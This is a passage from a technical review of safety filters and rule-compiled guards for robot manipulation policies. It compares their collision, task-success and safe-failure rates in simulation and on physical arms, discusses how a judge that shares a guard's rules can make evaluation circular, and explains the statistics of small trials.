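Agarwal could not show either that the filter changed mean task success or that it left success unchanged. Agarwal treated scenes as the samples because episodes in the same scene tend to succeed or fail for the same reasons. The six conditions use only 17 different scenes in total.

The test for a difference randomly swaps the filtered and unfiltered results of whole scenes many times and counts how often the swaps produce a gap as large as the real one. For task success, they did so often enough that the real gap could be due to chance.

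The lack of a significant change in success does not show that the filter has no effect. Agarwal counted two configurations as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lay within 3 percentage points of zero, a margin set before the experiments. Success fell by 1.55 points, so to meet this test the interval could extend at most 1.45 points further down. It extended beyond that because there were few scenes and the effects varied widely. The data are compatible with no loss of success and also with a loss of more than 3 points.

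By the same method, the filters differ significantly in only some comparisons. Agarwal ran AEGIS on the same episodes, and it collided in 35.74% of them, significantly more than Agarwal's filter, but its safe-success rate of 44.90% was not significantly lower. OSCBF, a filter that acts on motor torques, collided in 48.96% of episodes. When Agarwal enclosed the hazard in a sphere instead of an ellipsoid, OSCBF's collision rate in the 300 mm one-way condition fell from 31.73% to 25.80%, which was not significantly different from the 22.44% for Agarwal's filter. Much of the gap in that condition therefore came from how the filters represented the hazard.

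### Where the avoided collisions went

Avoiding a collision helps the task only if the robot then finishes it. On the 1,600 static episodes, Agarwal tested a version of the filter that guards the arm but keeps the hazard's estimated position fixed. It lowered collisions from 83.44% to 25.19% of episodes, a drop of 58 percentage points. Safe successes rose by 38 points. Safe failures, in which the robot avoids a collision but doesn't complete the task, rose by 20 points, from 1.50% to 21.94%. The increase in safe failures was therefore about a third of the reduction in collisions. Across the six hazard motions, the complete system did worse on this measure, at 45%.

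Guarding more of the arm makes this trade-off steeper. With only the gripper guarded, 31.31% of static episodes had a collision. Adding the wrist and forearm lowered that rate by another 6.12 points, but safe-success rose by only 1.32 points, from 51.56% to 52.88%, and safe failures accounted for the rest. Task success fell from 65.62% to 61.62%. The changes in success and safe-success were not statistically significant, so the size of the drop in task success is uncertain. Still, the extra coverage seems to have reduced collisions with the hazard without helping the task much.

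### Locating the lost protection

Agarwal also replaced parts of the system with perfect information from the simulator to find out which errors cause collisions. With an exact hazard position and shape, guarding the arm lowered static collisions to 14.44%, compared with 21.94% for guarding the gripper alone. Guarding the arm therefore still helps when there are no perception errors, but many collisions remain.

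The next comparison uses the hazard that moves 300 mm and stops:

| Information about the hazard | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% |
| Position fixed at the start | 30.29% |
| New detection at regular intervals | 30.13% |
| Detected shape, optical-flow tracking | 22.44% |
| Detected shape, true motion | 20.19% |
| Exact shape, true motion | 18.43% |

A fixed estimate gives a little over half of the protection available with perfect information, and tracking gives about 85%. Different detector prompts could explain some of that gap, but in a separate test with the same prompt, tracking still lowered collisions from about 30% to 23–25%. Updating the position at every step was no better than updating it every fifth step. With updates only every 80 steps (four seconds), the benefit almost disappeared.

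Repeated detection did not help because the system accepted a new position only if it was within 50 mm of the last one. This rule guards against the estimate jumping to another object, but it also rejects correct positions after a large movement. The system accepted at least one update in only 184 of 624 episodes. When the hazard stood still, repeated detection raised collisions by 8.81 points because the estimated shape changed from one detection to the next.

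A separate test on static scenes shows that a good initial estimate is not enough. The filter kept 72.6% of its benefit when Agarwal shifted the hazard's estimated position by 50 mm, but only 27.6% when the real hazard moved 50 mm away from a fixed estimate.

Even with perfect information, 18.43% of episodes still had a collision, so most of the remaining collisions in the table do not come from perception. Possible causes include the unguarded elbow, the object in the gripper, and the filter's approximate prediction of how the forearm will move.

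The six episodes in which the filter guarded the wrong object are easy to miss in these averages. The collision rate was 22.44% whether the vision-language model named the hazard or Agarwal supplied the correct description. But the model used the same wrong phrase in all six episodes, so the mistake was systematic. If all six came from one scene, the mistake affected one in eight of that scene's episodes. The filter would be much less reliable in a household with that object than the average suggests.

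### Reading the target from the policy

AEGIS and Agarwal's system both use a vision-language model to name the hazard. *Your Model Already Knows* presents KNOWS, a filter that works out what the robot is reaching for and treats every other object as a hazard. It identifies the target from an attention head, a small part of the policy's network that weights some regions of the image more than others. One head in π0.5 consistently concentrates on the object the policy is about to approach.

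At each step, KNOWS adds up the attention each object received over recent frames and divides the total by the object's area in the image, so that large objects do not score higher just because of their size. If one object scores clearly higher than the others, KNOWS removes it from the list of hazards. Otherwise, every object stays on the list. Reading the attention takes less than a millisecond. A separate network tracks the objects at every step, and a barrier condition keeps the gripper's ellipsoid away from the hazards.

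The study compares KNOWS with a fixed filter, which receives the hazard's exact position at the start and never updates it. On static scenes, averaged over the four suites and both levels, the unfiltered policy collided in 82.3% of episodes, the fixed filter in 20.8% and KNOWS in 27.4%. KNOWS had a safe-success rate of 56.8%, below the fixed filter's 59.4%.

The study also adds a third level, where the hazard moves between two points in 1.5 seconds and then stops. The results there are very different:

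| Moving hazard | Collision | Task success | Safe-success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 76.3% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Fixed filter | 70.8% | 63.5% | 25.5% |
| KNOWS | 26.9% | 69.1% | 55.8% |

The fixed filter provides almost no protection in this study, whereas a fixed estimate provided over half of the available protection in Agarwal's. The hazards in this study move adversarially, while many of those in Agarwal's move out of the way.

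KNOWS does worst in the Long suite. At Level II, it lowered success from 47.0% to 35.0% and collided in 39.5% of episodes, compared with 14.0% for the fixed filter. Treating every object except the current target as a hazard leaves the gripper less room, which may explain part of the drop in success. The study attributes the remaining collisions to the unguarded arm, errors in the estimated shapes, tracks that switch between objects, and differences between the commanded and actual motion.

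### Guarding the whole arm and the object it holds

A filter can keep the gripper and forearm clear of a glass but still let the dish in the gripper knock the glass over. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a filter that covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding.

Their filter needs no ellipsoids. It divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones, and solves Poisson's equation over the free space:

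∇²h = f, with f < 0 in free space and h = 0 on every obstacle's surface

In two dimensions, the solution is like the height of a rubber sheet pinned down along the obstacles and pushed up from below. It is zero at each obstacle and positive everywhere else, so it can serve as a barrier function for obstacles of any shape. The filter applies the barrier condition to hundreds of points on the arm and adds points around any object the robot grasps. It also computes the joint velocities itself, whereas Agarwal's filter has to predict how another controller will move the forearm.

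Wilkinson and colleagues tested the policy on SafeLIBERO alone, with AEGIS and with their own filter. They changed the test by using a stricter check for simulated contacts, slightly different success criteria, a higher control rate and correct labels for the obstacles, so their figures can be compared with one another but only roughly with those of other studies. The next table lists the static results from the studies that report all three rates.

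| Test | Filter | Collision | Task success | Safe-success | Safe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-link study | None | 83.4% | 60.0% | 15.1% | 1.5% |
| | AEGIS | 30.8% | 64.9% | 49.8% | 19.5% |
| | Complete multi-link system | 27.0% | 60.3% | 51.7% | 21.3% |
| Attention study | None | 82.3% | 56.4% | 15.8% | 1.9% |
| | Fixed, exact position | 20.8% | 70.4% | 59.4% | 19.8% |
| | KNOWS | 27.4% | 69.3% | 56.8% | 15.8% |
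| Whole-arm study | None | 76.9% | 49.1% | 18.3% | 4.8% |
| | AEGIS | 27.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% | 18.6% |
| | VLPSA, held object unguarded | 23.3% | 52.2% | 38.0% | 38.7% |
| | VLPSA | 8.8% | 55.5% | 52.1% | 39.1% |

VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as AEGIS, but its safe-success rate was no higher, because it failed safely twice as often. VLPSA is clearly the better choice for a robot working near something irreplaceable, but AEGIS may be better for one that has to put away dishes near plastic cups.

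Most of VLPSA's advantage comes from guarding the held object. Without that protection, VLPSA collided in 23.3% of episodes, not much below AEGIS's 27.0%. Held objects may also explain some of the no-contact episodes that remained with Agarwal's filter.

The effect on task success varies widely between suites. VLPSA raised success from 39.5% to 53.0% in the Long suite but lowered it from 49.5% to 39.0% in the Object suite, where 56% of episodes ended safely without completing the task. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that the policy sometimes tried to pick up the wrong object, which the filter blocked it from touching. In other episodes, the arm held the right object, but the policy kept trying a blocked route instead of planning a longer way round.

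The remaining collisions are attributed to obstacles the cameras did not capture, held objects that slipped in the gripper, and quirks of the simulator's contact model.

### Safety rules given in words

All these filters protect objects from contact. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tried to train a single filter that enforces whatever rule a user writes, such as "avoid the milk box". It builds on the learned reachability values that Nakamura and colleagues used to prevent spills, but its network receives the written rule together with the camera images, so it can assign different values to the same scene under different rules.

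If the value for the policy's command is too low, the filter generates alternative commands and, from those it judges safe, chooses the one closest to the original.

Tabbara and colleagues compared a controller with and without the filter on their own simulated tasks, using 50 scenes for each task. In one, the robot moves a block past some objects it is allowed to touch and others it is not. The unfiltered controller always succeeded but hit a forbidden object in 76% of episodes. With the filter, collisions fell to 46% and success to 40%. In the other collision task, wiping a table, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, while the average share of dirt wiped away dropped from 62% to 6%.

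These figures do not show whether safe-success improved in the block-moving task. Without the filter, it was 24%, because every episode succeeded and 24% were collision-free. With the filter, it could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

Better vision would solve only part of the problem. With a version of the filter that received exact object positions, the robot completed the block task more often (in 60% of episodes) but still collided in 46%. The learned safety values were therefore inaccurate even with perfect information about the scene.

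The filter responded to the wording of the rule. In scenes with two objects, it let the arm touch the permitted object in 74% of episodes and the forbidden one in 26%. With objects not seen in training, the figures were 60% and 52%, so it barely distinguished permitted objects from forbidden ones. The results were better in a block-stacking task, where the rule named the next block to grasp. The unfiltered controller never followed the order, but with the filter, the robot grasped only correct blocks in 80% of three-block episodes.

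### Corrections that lead the policy astray

Part of the rise in safe failures occurs because a policy trained on demonstrations is most reliable in situations like those demonstrated. If a filter lifts the gripper over a glass, the gripper may end up higher than in any demonstration. The next camera images then differ from those in the training data, the policy's commands become less reliable, and the gripper can drift even further from the demonstrated positions. *VLSA* reports this behaviour with AEGIS, where the arm avoided the hazard but then moved erratically at an unusual height and never returned to the task.

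Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, argue that a filter should therefore change the robot's speed and leave its path alone. Their filter, PACS, works as follows:

1. It converts an action chunk into a smooth trajectory for the joints.
2. At each safety step, up to 1,000 times a second, it calculates the space the robot could occupy if it continued briefly and then braked to a stop along the same path.
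3. It calculates where moving objects could be during that time, given their maximum speed and the measurement error.
4. If the two regions do not overlap, the robot continues. If they do, the robot carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check.

A second mode allows contact if the robot is moving too slowly to cause pain or injury. The policy receives joint angles and images but no speeds, so its inputs remain familiar when the robot slows down on its usual path.

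Römer and colleagues tested PACS on three simulated tasks with a ball moving across the table, using small policies trained on 200 demonstrations each. The policies succeeded in 70% of runs on average with braking switched off and in 69% or 72% with PACS, depending on the mode, so braking itself had almost no effect on success. With a barrier filter, they succeeded in 4%. The original controller, which had no safety filter, succeeded in 91% of runs. Most of the drop from 91% probably came from converting hand commands into joint motions, which PACS requires.

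The barrier filter's 4% is hard to reconcile with the SafeLIBERO results, where barrier filters often raised success. The policies may explain some of the difference, since π0.5 learned from far more varied data and may recover better from unfamiliar positions. The hazards also differ, since a stationary object on SafeLIBERO often blocks the task until the robot goes round it, whereas the moving ball eventually leaves.

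On a physical arm sorting blocks beside a person, PACS completed the task in 80% of 30 runs, compared with 43% for a barrier filter and 77% with no filter. In the recorded paths, the barrier filter pushed the robot's hand outside the region covered by the demonstrations. Across four combinations of task and policy, PACS had no safety violations, while every unfiltered run had at least one. These violations include moments when a collision was merely possible under the filter's conservative assumptions, so the unfiltered runs did not all end in contact.

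PACS relies on obstacles moving away, as a person's hand does. If a glass stays in the planned path, the robot stops in front of it and waits until time runs out. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving objects and left stationary ones to future work on replanning. In many of SafeLIBERO's Level II scenes, the robot would therefore probably avoid a collision but fail the task.

### From simulated scenes to a real kitchen

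These comparisons keep the policy and starting scenes the same while changing the filter, so they provide evidence that is unavailable from a passive audit. Others have reproduced the main SafeLIBERO result. Across the original study and two later re-runs, AEGIS lowered π0.5's collision rate from 77–83% to 27–31%. The effect on task success is less consistent and depends on the suite, the filter and how the hazard moves.

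These percentages would not apply in a home kitchen, because every SafeLIBERO scene has a hazard deliberately placed near the target or in the robot's path. The unfiltered collision rate is therefore much higher than a household should expect. If only 5% of tasks had such a hazard, a filter that lowered collisions in those tasks by 50 percentage points would lower the overall rate by 2.5 points. SafeLIBERO also can't measure how often a filter disrupts tasks with no hazard. AEGIS always selects the most critical obstacle, so in those tasks it may treat a harmless object as a hazard.

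Perception is also easier in simulation. Agarwal's system used depth readings taken directly from the simulator, without the gaps and noise of a real depth camera, and Wilkinson and colleagues supplied the correct obstacle labels. Many real depth sensors also miss glass because they measure through it to whatever is behind.

Safe failures need no human help in simulation because the simulator resets the scene, but in a real kitchen someone may have to take the dish from the gripper before the robot can try again.

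## Safety rules compiled into guards, and guards that score themselves

Laboratories already have many safety rules, but they are written for people. Most of the filters compared so far keep an arm away from an object, which covers few of these rules. Tabbara and colleagues trained a network to estimate danger directly from a written rule. In a compiled guard, a language model first turns each rule into a fixed check before the run, and ordinary code applies the check while the robot works, so people can read the check before relying on it.

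### From a sentence to a blocked pour

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, built a guard of this kind for simulated laboratory robots. One of their examples is the rule "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of bleach, and it releases toxic chlorine gas when it meets hydrochloric acid. The rule becomes six fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Use in the check |
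|---|---|---|
| Constraint type | Chemical incompatibility | Selects a check function from a library |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite | Links the rule to particular containers |
| Action scope | Pour, transfer, mix | Turns the check on for these actions only |
| Predicate | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance | Gives the condition to test |
| Severity | High | Sets the priority of the log entry |
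| Response | Block | Determines what happens to the command |

The sentence names only one of the two chemicals. The other presumably comes from the surrounding document, such as a safety sheet for hydrochloric acid.

A compiler then looks up the chemicals in a registry and builds the check. If a field is missing or no check function fits, the compiler rejects the rule, which leaves the robot with no check for that hazard.

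During a run, the guard keeps a record of what each container holds, how full it is and how hot it is. Suppose the policy tries to pour acid into a beaker of bleach. Pouring is in the rule's scope, the record shows bleach in the beaker, and the registry lists the two as incompatible, so the guard blocks the command. If the beaker is empty, the guard passes the command and records that the beaker now contains acid. It would block a later attempt to add bleach. Other rules can modify a command instead of blocking it.

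The guard does not simulate the reaction, so it allows a dangerous pair that is missing from the registry. It also depends on its record of what each container holds. In a real laboratory, someone could fill a beaker by hand, and the record would still show it as empty.

Yang and colleagues add a motion filter that keeps the hand inside a fixed workspace and the joints away from their limits, and caps joint speeds at 80% of the maximum. The filter resembles a barrier filter but solves no optimisation problem, and they claim no guarantee for it.

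### Checks written for the scene

Yang and colleagues use a fixed library of check functions, while other systems have a model write new checks for the scene in front of the robot.

In *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o lists the constraints for each stage of a task and writes a short program to test them. If the robot is carrying bread in a pan, for example, cameras track a few points on the pan, and the program reports a failure when the pan tilts by more than 15°. The robot then stops and GPT-4o makes a new plan. The program runs without further calls to the model, so it can check the scene continuously.

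In one simulated stacking test, the robot's suction cup had a 0.3 probability of dropping its block at each step. The robot succeeded in 22% of episodes without a monitor, 77% with one that repeatedly queried a vision-language model, and 88% with the generated code. Zhou and colleagues measure task success and time but not unsafe events. They note that there is no standard way to score how accurately a monitor anticipates failures.

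*RoboSafe* (2025) applies a similar idea to household agents that choose whole actions, such as turning on a microwave. A vision-language model writes conditions for the current scene, for example that the robot must not be holding a knife, fork or hammer. A Python program tests these conditions before the action. Other conditions concern timing, for example that the robot must turn off a stove within two steps of turning it on.

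This study does have a baseline without a guard. Three simulated agents carried out hazardous instructions in 84.1% of cases without the guard and 4.8% with it. Their success rate on harmless tasks fell from 96.2% to 89.0% with the guard. The hazardous instructions included pouring water on a laptop, so these figures show how well the guard stops harmful requests but provide little evidence about accidents during ordinary tasks.

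The same test shows how narrow a fixed set of rules can be. AgentSpec, a guard with hand-written rules, refused hazardous instructions for the right reason in only 25.3% of cases, compared with 89.9% for the guard with generated conditions. That guard's developers ran the comparison and gave their guard eight examples from the same benchmark.

*HomeGuard* (2026) attributes the difficulty to cluttered rooms, where objects can interact in more ways than anyone could write predicates for. Generated checks can cover more of these cases, but the robot depends on them before anyone has reviewed them.

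### Translating rules from a new source

Yang and colleagues tested their system in three stages, and each provides a different kind of evidence. In the first, they tested rule grounding, the translation of a sentence into the six fields.

They collected 203 rules from laboratory manuals, chemical hazard statements, safety references and instructions that experts wrote for robots. Paraphrasing brought the total to 812, and five annotators decided the correct fields by majority vote. The main test used rules from a source that the model had not seen in training, which is roughly what would happen if a laboratory used the model with its own manual.

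The best version used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with fine-tuning, restrictions on its output format and pattern matching for chemical names. It reached an F1 score of 79.4 out of 100 on action scope but reproduced only 23.1% of the predicates exactly. When the training data included other rules from the same sources, the action scope score was 93.8.

If the model leaves "transfer" out of the scope, the check doesn't run when the robot transfers a liquid. If it gets the predicate wrong, the check runs but may test the wrong condition.

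### Seventy unsafe scenarios

The second test runs the compiled checks on scripted sequences of laboratory states, with 70 unsafe scenarios in seven hazard categories and 30 safe ones. As with failure detectors tested on recorded runs, no robot acts on the results.

| Source of the rules | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | False alarms, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 34 | 9 |
| Best language-model version | 41 | 7 |
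| Perfect labels | 54 | 4 |

Even with every field correct, the guard misses 16 unsafe scenarios because the library lacks the kinds of check needed to catch them, such as one that tracks the heat from a reaction. The best language-model version misses 29 scenarios, so even perfect translation would leave more than half of its misses. The four false alarms that occur with every field correct must also come from the checks or the scenarios.

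Even without a safety layer, the same scoring gives seven catches and one false alarm, presumably because a few of the unsafe scenarios end harmlessly anyway. The guard is therefore not responsible for every catch. The researchers also chose the scenarios, so 16 out of 70 does not estimate how often a real laboratory would meet a hazard that the rules don't cover.

The replay is a weak test of the predicates. When the rules came from a new source, the partial-match score for predicates fell from 87.5% to 20.4% in this part of the study (the main results give 36.7%), but the share of unsafe scenarios caught barely changed, from 58.6% to 58.2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that knowing when to apply a check provides much of the protection. They also note that the score can count equivalent conditions, such as "temp > 80" and "80 < temp", as different. Another possibility is that few scenarios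 depend on the exact condition. For example, a guard with the wrong temperature limit could pass a test in which every unsafe liquid was far too hot.

### The fall from 39.5% to 23.8%

*LabGuard* reports in its abstract that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% "after monitor compilation". Both figures come from guarded runs, and the comparison has no unguarded baseline, although the wording suggests one. The first guard used rules translated by Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning, and the second used rules from the best version.

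The figures therefore measure the value of better translation. The guard built by pattern matching had unsafe events in 34.2% of episodes, fewer than the guard from the untuned language model. The best version improved on pattern matching by 10.4 percentage points, compared with 15.7 over the untuned model. Results also varied considerably depending on which of the four sources was left out of training, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points for the untuned model and 6.4 for the best version.

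The best version has a success rate of 81.2% in this comparison, but the task-by-task results for the complete guard average 72.4%. The two sets of results must cover different runs or weight the tasks differently.

### Live runs without a comparable baseline

The third test puts the guard between a policy and a simulated robot. The policy is ACT, a small network that outputs action chunks, trained on about 50 demonstrations for each task. The runs use the simulator for laboratory robots from *LabUtopia* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

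The guard changed between 0.07% and 0.42% of control steps, depending on the task. Average success rose from 68.0% to 72.4%, with gains on all 14 tasks. The largest gain, 13.4 points on a liquid-heating task, could be due to chance, since there were only three random seeds. Still, the guard is unlikely to reduce success by much, because success rose on every task.

The evidence on safety is much weaker. The active guard logged 0.2 to 0.6 violations per episode, but there is no figure for the unguarded policy because it ran without a guard to log violations. The guard's count is also hard to interpret on its own. If the log includes dangerous commands that the guard blocked, a better guard may record more violations. If it includes only violations that the guard failed to prevent, the count leaves out any hazard the guard cannot detect.

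The number of episodes is also unclear. Yang and colleagues report ten episodes for each of three seeds in their summary of the tests but 30 per seed in the run details, which gives a total of either 30 or 90 per task. Most of the reported success rates fit neither total. For example, a rate of 95.0% would require 28.5 successes in 30 episodes or 85.5 in 90. Excluded episodes or intermediate rounding might explain some of these values.

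### The pouring test

A separate test uses a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour from a weak policy. A checker scores every run afterwards, whether or not a guard was active.

| Configuration | Task success | Violations per episode | Steps per episode | Violations per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 10% | 2.8 | 487 | 5.7 |
| Motion filter only | 30% | 0.9 | 531 | 1.7 |
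| Complete guard | 40% | 0.6 | 548 | 1.1 |

The last column gives violations per 1,000 steps, which are 5.7 without the guard (2.8 / 487) and 1.1 with it (0.6 / 548). Violations fall by 79% per episode and 81% per step, so the longer guarded episodes make little difference here. Unequal exposure can distort other comparisons much more.

Most of this reduction does not require any written rule. The motion filter, which uses fixed limits on position and speed, lowered violations from 2.8 to 0.9 per episode by itself. The chemical-rule checker and the plan checker, each used alone, left between 1.5 and 2.1. The pouring test is therefore better evidence for limiting the arm's motion than for translating safety manuals.

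The sample is also small. The stated design has 30 episodes per configuration, again ten for each of three seeds, but all six success rates in the full test are multiples of 10%. That would be expected from ten episodes and rather surprising from 30. If there were only ten, the rise from 10% to 40% would be a change from one success to four. The results have no error ranges, and a few bad episodes could account for many of the violations.

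### A judge with the guard's own rules

In their main text, Yang and colleagues call the judge in the pouring test independent of the guard. In an appendix, they write that each run goes through "the same compiled-monitor checker". The checker uses the guard's criteria, and the two descriptions are consistent if "independent" means only that it runs separately, after the episode.

Such a judge measures whether the robot complied with the encoded rules. It applies the same standard to guarded and unguarded runs, so the fall from 2.8 to 0.6 is a valid comparison of compliance. The fall does not establish that the robot did less harm overall, because the judge does not count harms that the rules omit. If the guard and the judge share a temperature limit that is too high, the guard allows the overheated liquid and the judge counts the run as safe.

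In the replay test with perfect labels, the guard catches 54 of the 70 unsafe scenarios, or 77%. A judge limited to the same rules would count only the 54 scenarios those rules cover as unsafe, so it would give the guard a score of 100%.

A guard can also cause harm. Suppose 100 unguarded runs contain 20 harmful events, and the rules cover 12 of them. The guard prevents ten of the 12, but its sudden stops cause three spills that no rule covers. By the judge's count, harmful events fall from 12 to two, or 83%, while the true total falls from 20 to 13, or 35%.

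Evaluation can also be circular when the scoring monitor never intervenes, because the same rules may have been used to select the training data. Peng and colleagues state that they selected their training demonstrations with the same automata that later scored the trained policies. A gap in those rules would let unsafe demonstrations into the training data, and the scoring would then miss the unsafe behaviour that the policies learned from them.

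*AgentTrust* (2026), which concerns software agents, calls a related problem self-refereeing. When the same people develop the guard and the benchmark, the benchmark favours the guard's strengths. The paper's remedies include adding 630 test scenarios in categories missing from its original benchmark and publishing the labels so that others can dispute them. These remedies are only partial, because the same developers wrote the guard and the new scenarios.

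### Separating the judge from the guard

A fair comparison must score every run with the same evaluator, using its own sensors and its own definition of harm, fixed before anyone sees the results. The sensors must be separate because an evaluator that relies on the guard's container record repeats any mistakes in it. The definition must be based on the harms that matter, such as spilled liquid, broken glass or a dangerous mixture, rather than on the checks in the library.

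For a physical pouring robot, the judge could use a balance under the work surface and a camera that the guard does not read. A person could review the video without knowing which runs had the guard. Ordinary robot sensors are not enough. *PREVENT* (2025) points out that a mobile laboratory robot cannot detect small spills, vials or contaminated gloves in its way with laser scanners and force sensors, and that a dropped vial may go unnoticed.

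In simulation, much of the information a judge needs is already available. Li and colleagues' simulator models contacts and represents liquids as particles, so a judge could count broken contact rules and liquid outside the containers without relying on the guard. The simulator is less suitable for judging chemical harm because it uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to infer what a mixture will produce. A judge would need a separate reference table of dangerous combinations to assess that harm.

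*Physical Agentic AI* (2026) comes closer to this design. It studies simulated robot crews that take orders from a language model, and introduces the same eight faults with and without a guard that checks each order. Without the guard, all eight faulty orders got through and six made a robot move. With it, all eight were refused before the faulty action began. Robot movement can be observed without the guard's log, so this comparison is more informative than a count of refusals. However, eight chosen faults cannot establish a rate, and movement is only a stand-in for harm.

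A separate judge can still be wrong, so its verdicts need to be compared with human verdicts, as Huang and colleagues did for their audit. That comparison should include runs the judge marked safe and harms that the guard's rules don't describe.

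## Trials on physical robots and records from workplaces

Trials on physical robots are far smaller than simulated ones because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. Agarwal's hardware trial had 32 episodes on an SO-101, a small tabletop arm. It covered four placement tasks, such as putting a sugar cube in a cup, with a bottle or box in the way. The arm attempted each task four times with the multi-link filter and four times without it, and a person moved the hazard by hand.

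The arm touched the hazard in 11 of the 16 episodes without the filter and in 3 of the 16 with it. It completed the placement in 13 episodes without the filter and 11 with it.

### What 16 episodes can establish

The contact rate is 69% without the filter and 19% with it, but another 16 episodes could easily have given different figures. The exact 95% confidence intervals, calculated to contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated trials, are 41% to 89% without the filter and 4% to 46% with it.

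Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such an uneven split if the filter made no difference. There were 14 episodes with contact. If chance alone divided the 32 episodes into two groups of 16, the probability that the filtered group would receive exactly 3 of the 14 is

C(16, 3) × C(16, 11) / C(32, 14) = 0.52%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Including the even more lopsided splits brings this to 0.57%, and allowing for the same splits in the other direction doubles it, for a p-value of about 0.011. An approximate 95% interval for the reduction in contacts runs from 16 to 71 percentage points. The filter therefore probably did reduce contacts, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

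The difference in completed tasks could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.69). The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 40 percentage points to a gain of 17.

Agarwal doesn't report how many physical episodes were both complete and free of contact, but the totals imply between 2 and 5 without the filter and between 8 and 11 with it. There were therefore more such episodes with the filter, regardless of how contacts and completions overlapped.

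These calculations assume that the episodes are independent, but attempts at the same task may tend to end the same way, as attempts in the same simulated scene do. If outcomes within a task had a correlation of 0.3, the 16 episodes would give about as much information as 8 independent ones.

Agarwal reports only the counts, without the paired tests used in simulation, because there were few episodes and a person moved the hazard. A paired test compares matching runs, and a person can't repeat a hand movement exactly. Four tasks are also too few for the simulation test, which swaps the results of whole scenes. They allow only 2⁴ = 16 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. The test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the arm had hit the hazard in every unfiltered episode and in no filtered one.

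### Counts from the other filters

The hardware evidence for the other filters is less comparable. Römer and colleagues ran 30 episodes for each combination of task, policy and filter setting. The robot sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a person's hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. They report task success as rounded rates, so the counts in the table are calculated from those rates.

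| Trial | Episodes per setting | Unsafe event | Unsafe episodes, without → with filter | Completed, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, placement | 16 | Arm touches the hazard | 11 → 3 | 13 → 11 |
| Römer and colleagues, sorting | 30 | Collision is possible while the robot moves | 30 → 0 | 23 → 24 |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 30 | Possible impact exceeds an energy limit | 30 → 0 | 30 → 29 |
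| Handover, SmolVLA | 30 | Same | 30 → 0 | 23 → 24 |
| Feeding | 30 | Same | 30 → 0 | 19 → 19 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Demonstrations only | None counted | No rates | No rates |
| *Your Model Already Knows* | No physical trial | – | – | – |

Römer and colleagues counted possible collisions as violations along with actual ones, so their drop from 30 to 0 is weaker evidence than it appears beside Agarwal's result. By this measure, the unfiltered policies were unsafe in 56% of time steps on average. The filter enforces the same condition used to count violations, so the zeros mainly confirm that it worked as designed. A force sensor on the hand or printed face would have provided separate evidence about harm.

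Nakamura and colleagues' test with the open bag of sweets has fewer episodes, but anyone can see whether the sweets spilled. Spills fell from 11 in 15 runs to 4 in 15 (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.027).

Wilkinson and colleagues demonstrated their filter on a physical arm. In one continuous run, the robot moved a banana into a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. Their evidence of safety is that the filter's own barrier value stayed positive throughout. That value depends on a map built from two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, so an object missing from the map would not lower it. The map also lags behind fast objects, since it updates 40 times a second and an obstacle moving at 1 m/s travels 2.5 cm between updates. Some obstacles approach too quickly for the arm to avoid them within its speed limits.

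### How few trials bound a rare event

A trial with no unsafe events does not show that the rate is zero. If an event has probability *p* in each independent episode, the chance of seeing none in *n* episodes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

Sixteen episodes without an event give an upper bound of about 17% on the event rate. At that rate, a robot that performs the task 20 times a day would have more than three events daily, on average.

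To bring the bound below 1 in 1,000, the robot has to complete about 3,000 episodes without an event. Römer and colleagues' successful sorting runs with the filter took 33 seconds on average, so 3,000 similar runs would take about 27 hours, and a two-minute reset after each would add 100 hours. If one event occurs, the robot has to complete about 4,740 episodes in total.

Comparing two low rates takes even more episodes. A trial needs about 2,300 episodes with each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%. The physical trials above could detect an effect only because they staged the hazard in every episode and the unfiltered policies were unsafe most of the time.

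Zero counts also make policies look more different than the data justify. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) scored three policies that flip and serve a pancake. One policy collided in 2 of 17 runs (12%), and another had no collisions in 23 runs. The upper bound on the second policy's collision rate is also 12%, so these runs do not show that it is safer.

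### Stopping a trial early

Researchers want to stop running trials once the answer is clear, but repeating an ordinary significance test raises the false positive rate. If they test after each of five equal batches and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, they will report a difference between two identical systems about 14% of the time. Cao and colleagues' betting test avoids this problem.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed a test called STEP that allows a check after every pair of runs. It works as follows:

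1. Before the trial, the researchers choose the acceptable rate of false claims α and the maximum number of runs *N* for each system.
2. For each possible pair of success counts, a program calculates how likely the pair would be if the systems were equally good. It repeats this for many possible success rates.
3. The program marks as many of these pairs as it can as stopping points, while keeping the total probability of a false claim within a budget. The budget grows by α/*N* with each pair of runs.
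4. During the trial, the researchers compare their counts with the stopping points. If they reach *N* without a decision, the test makes no claim.

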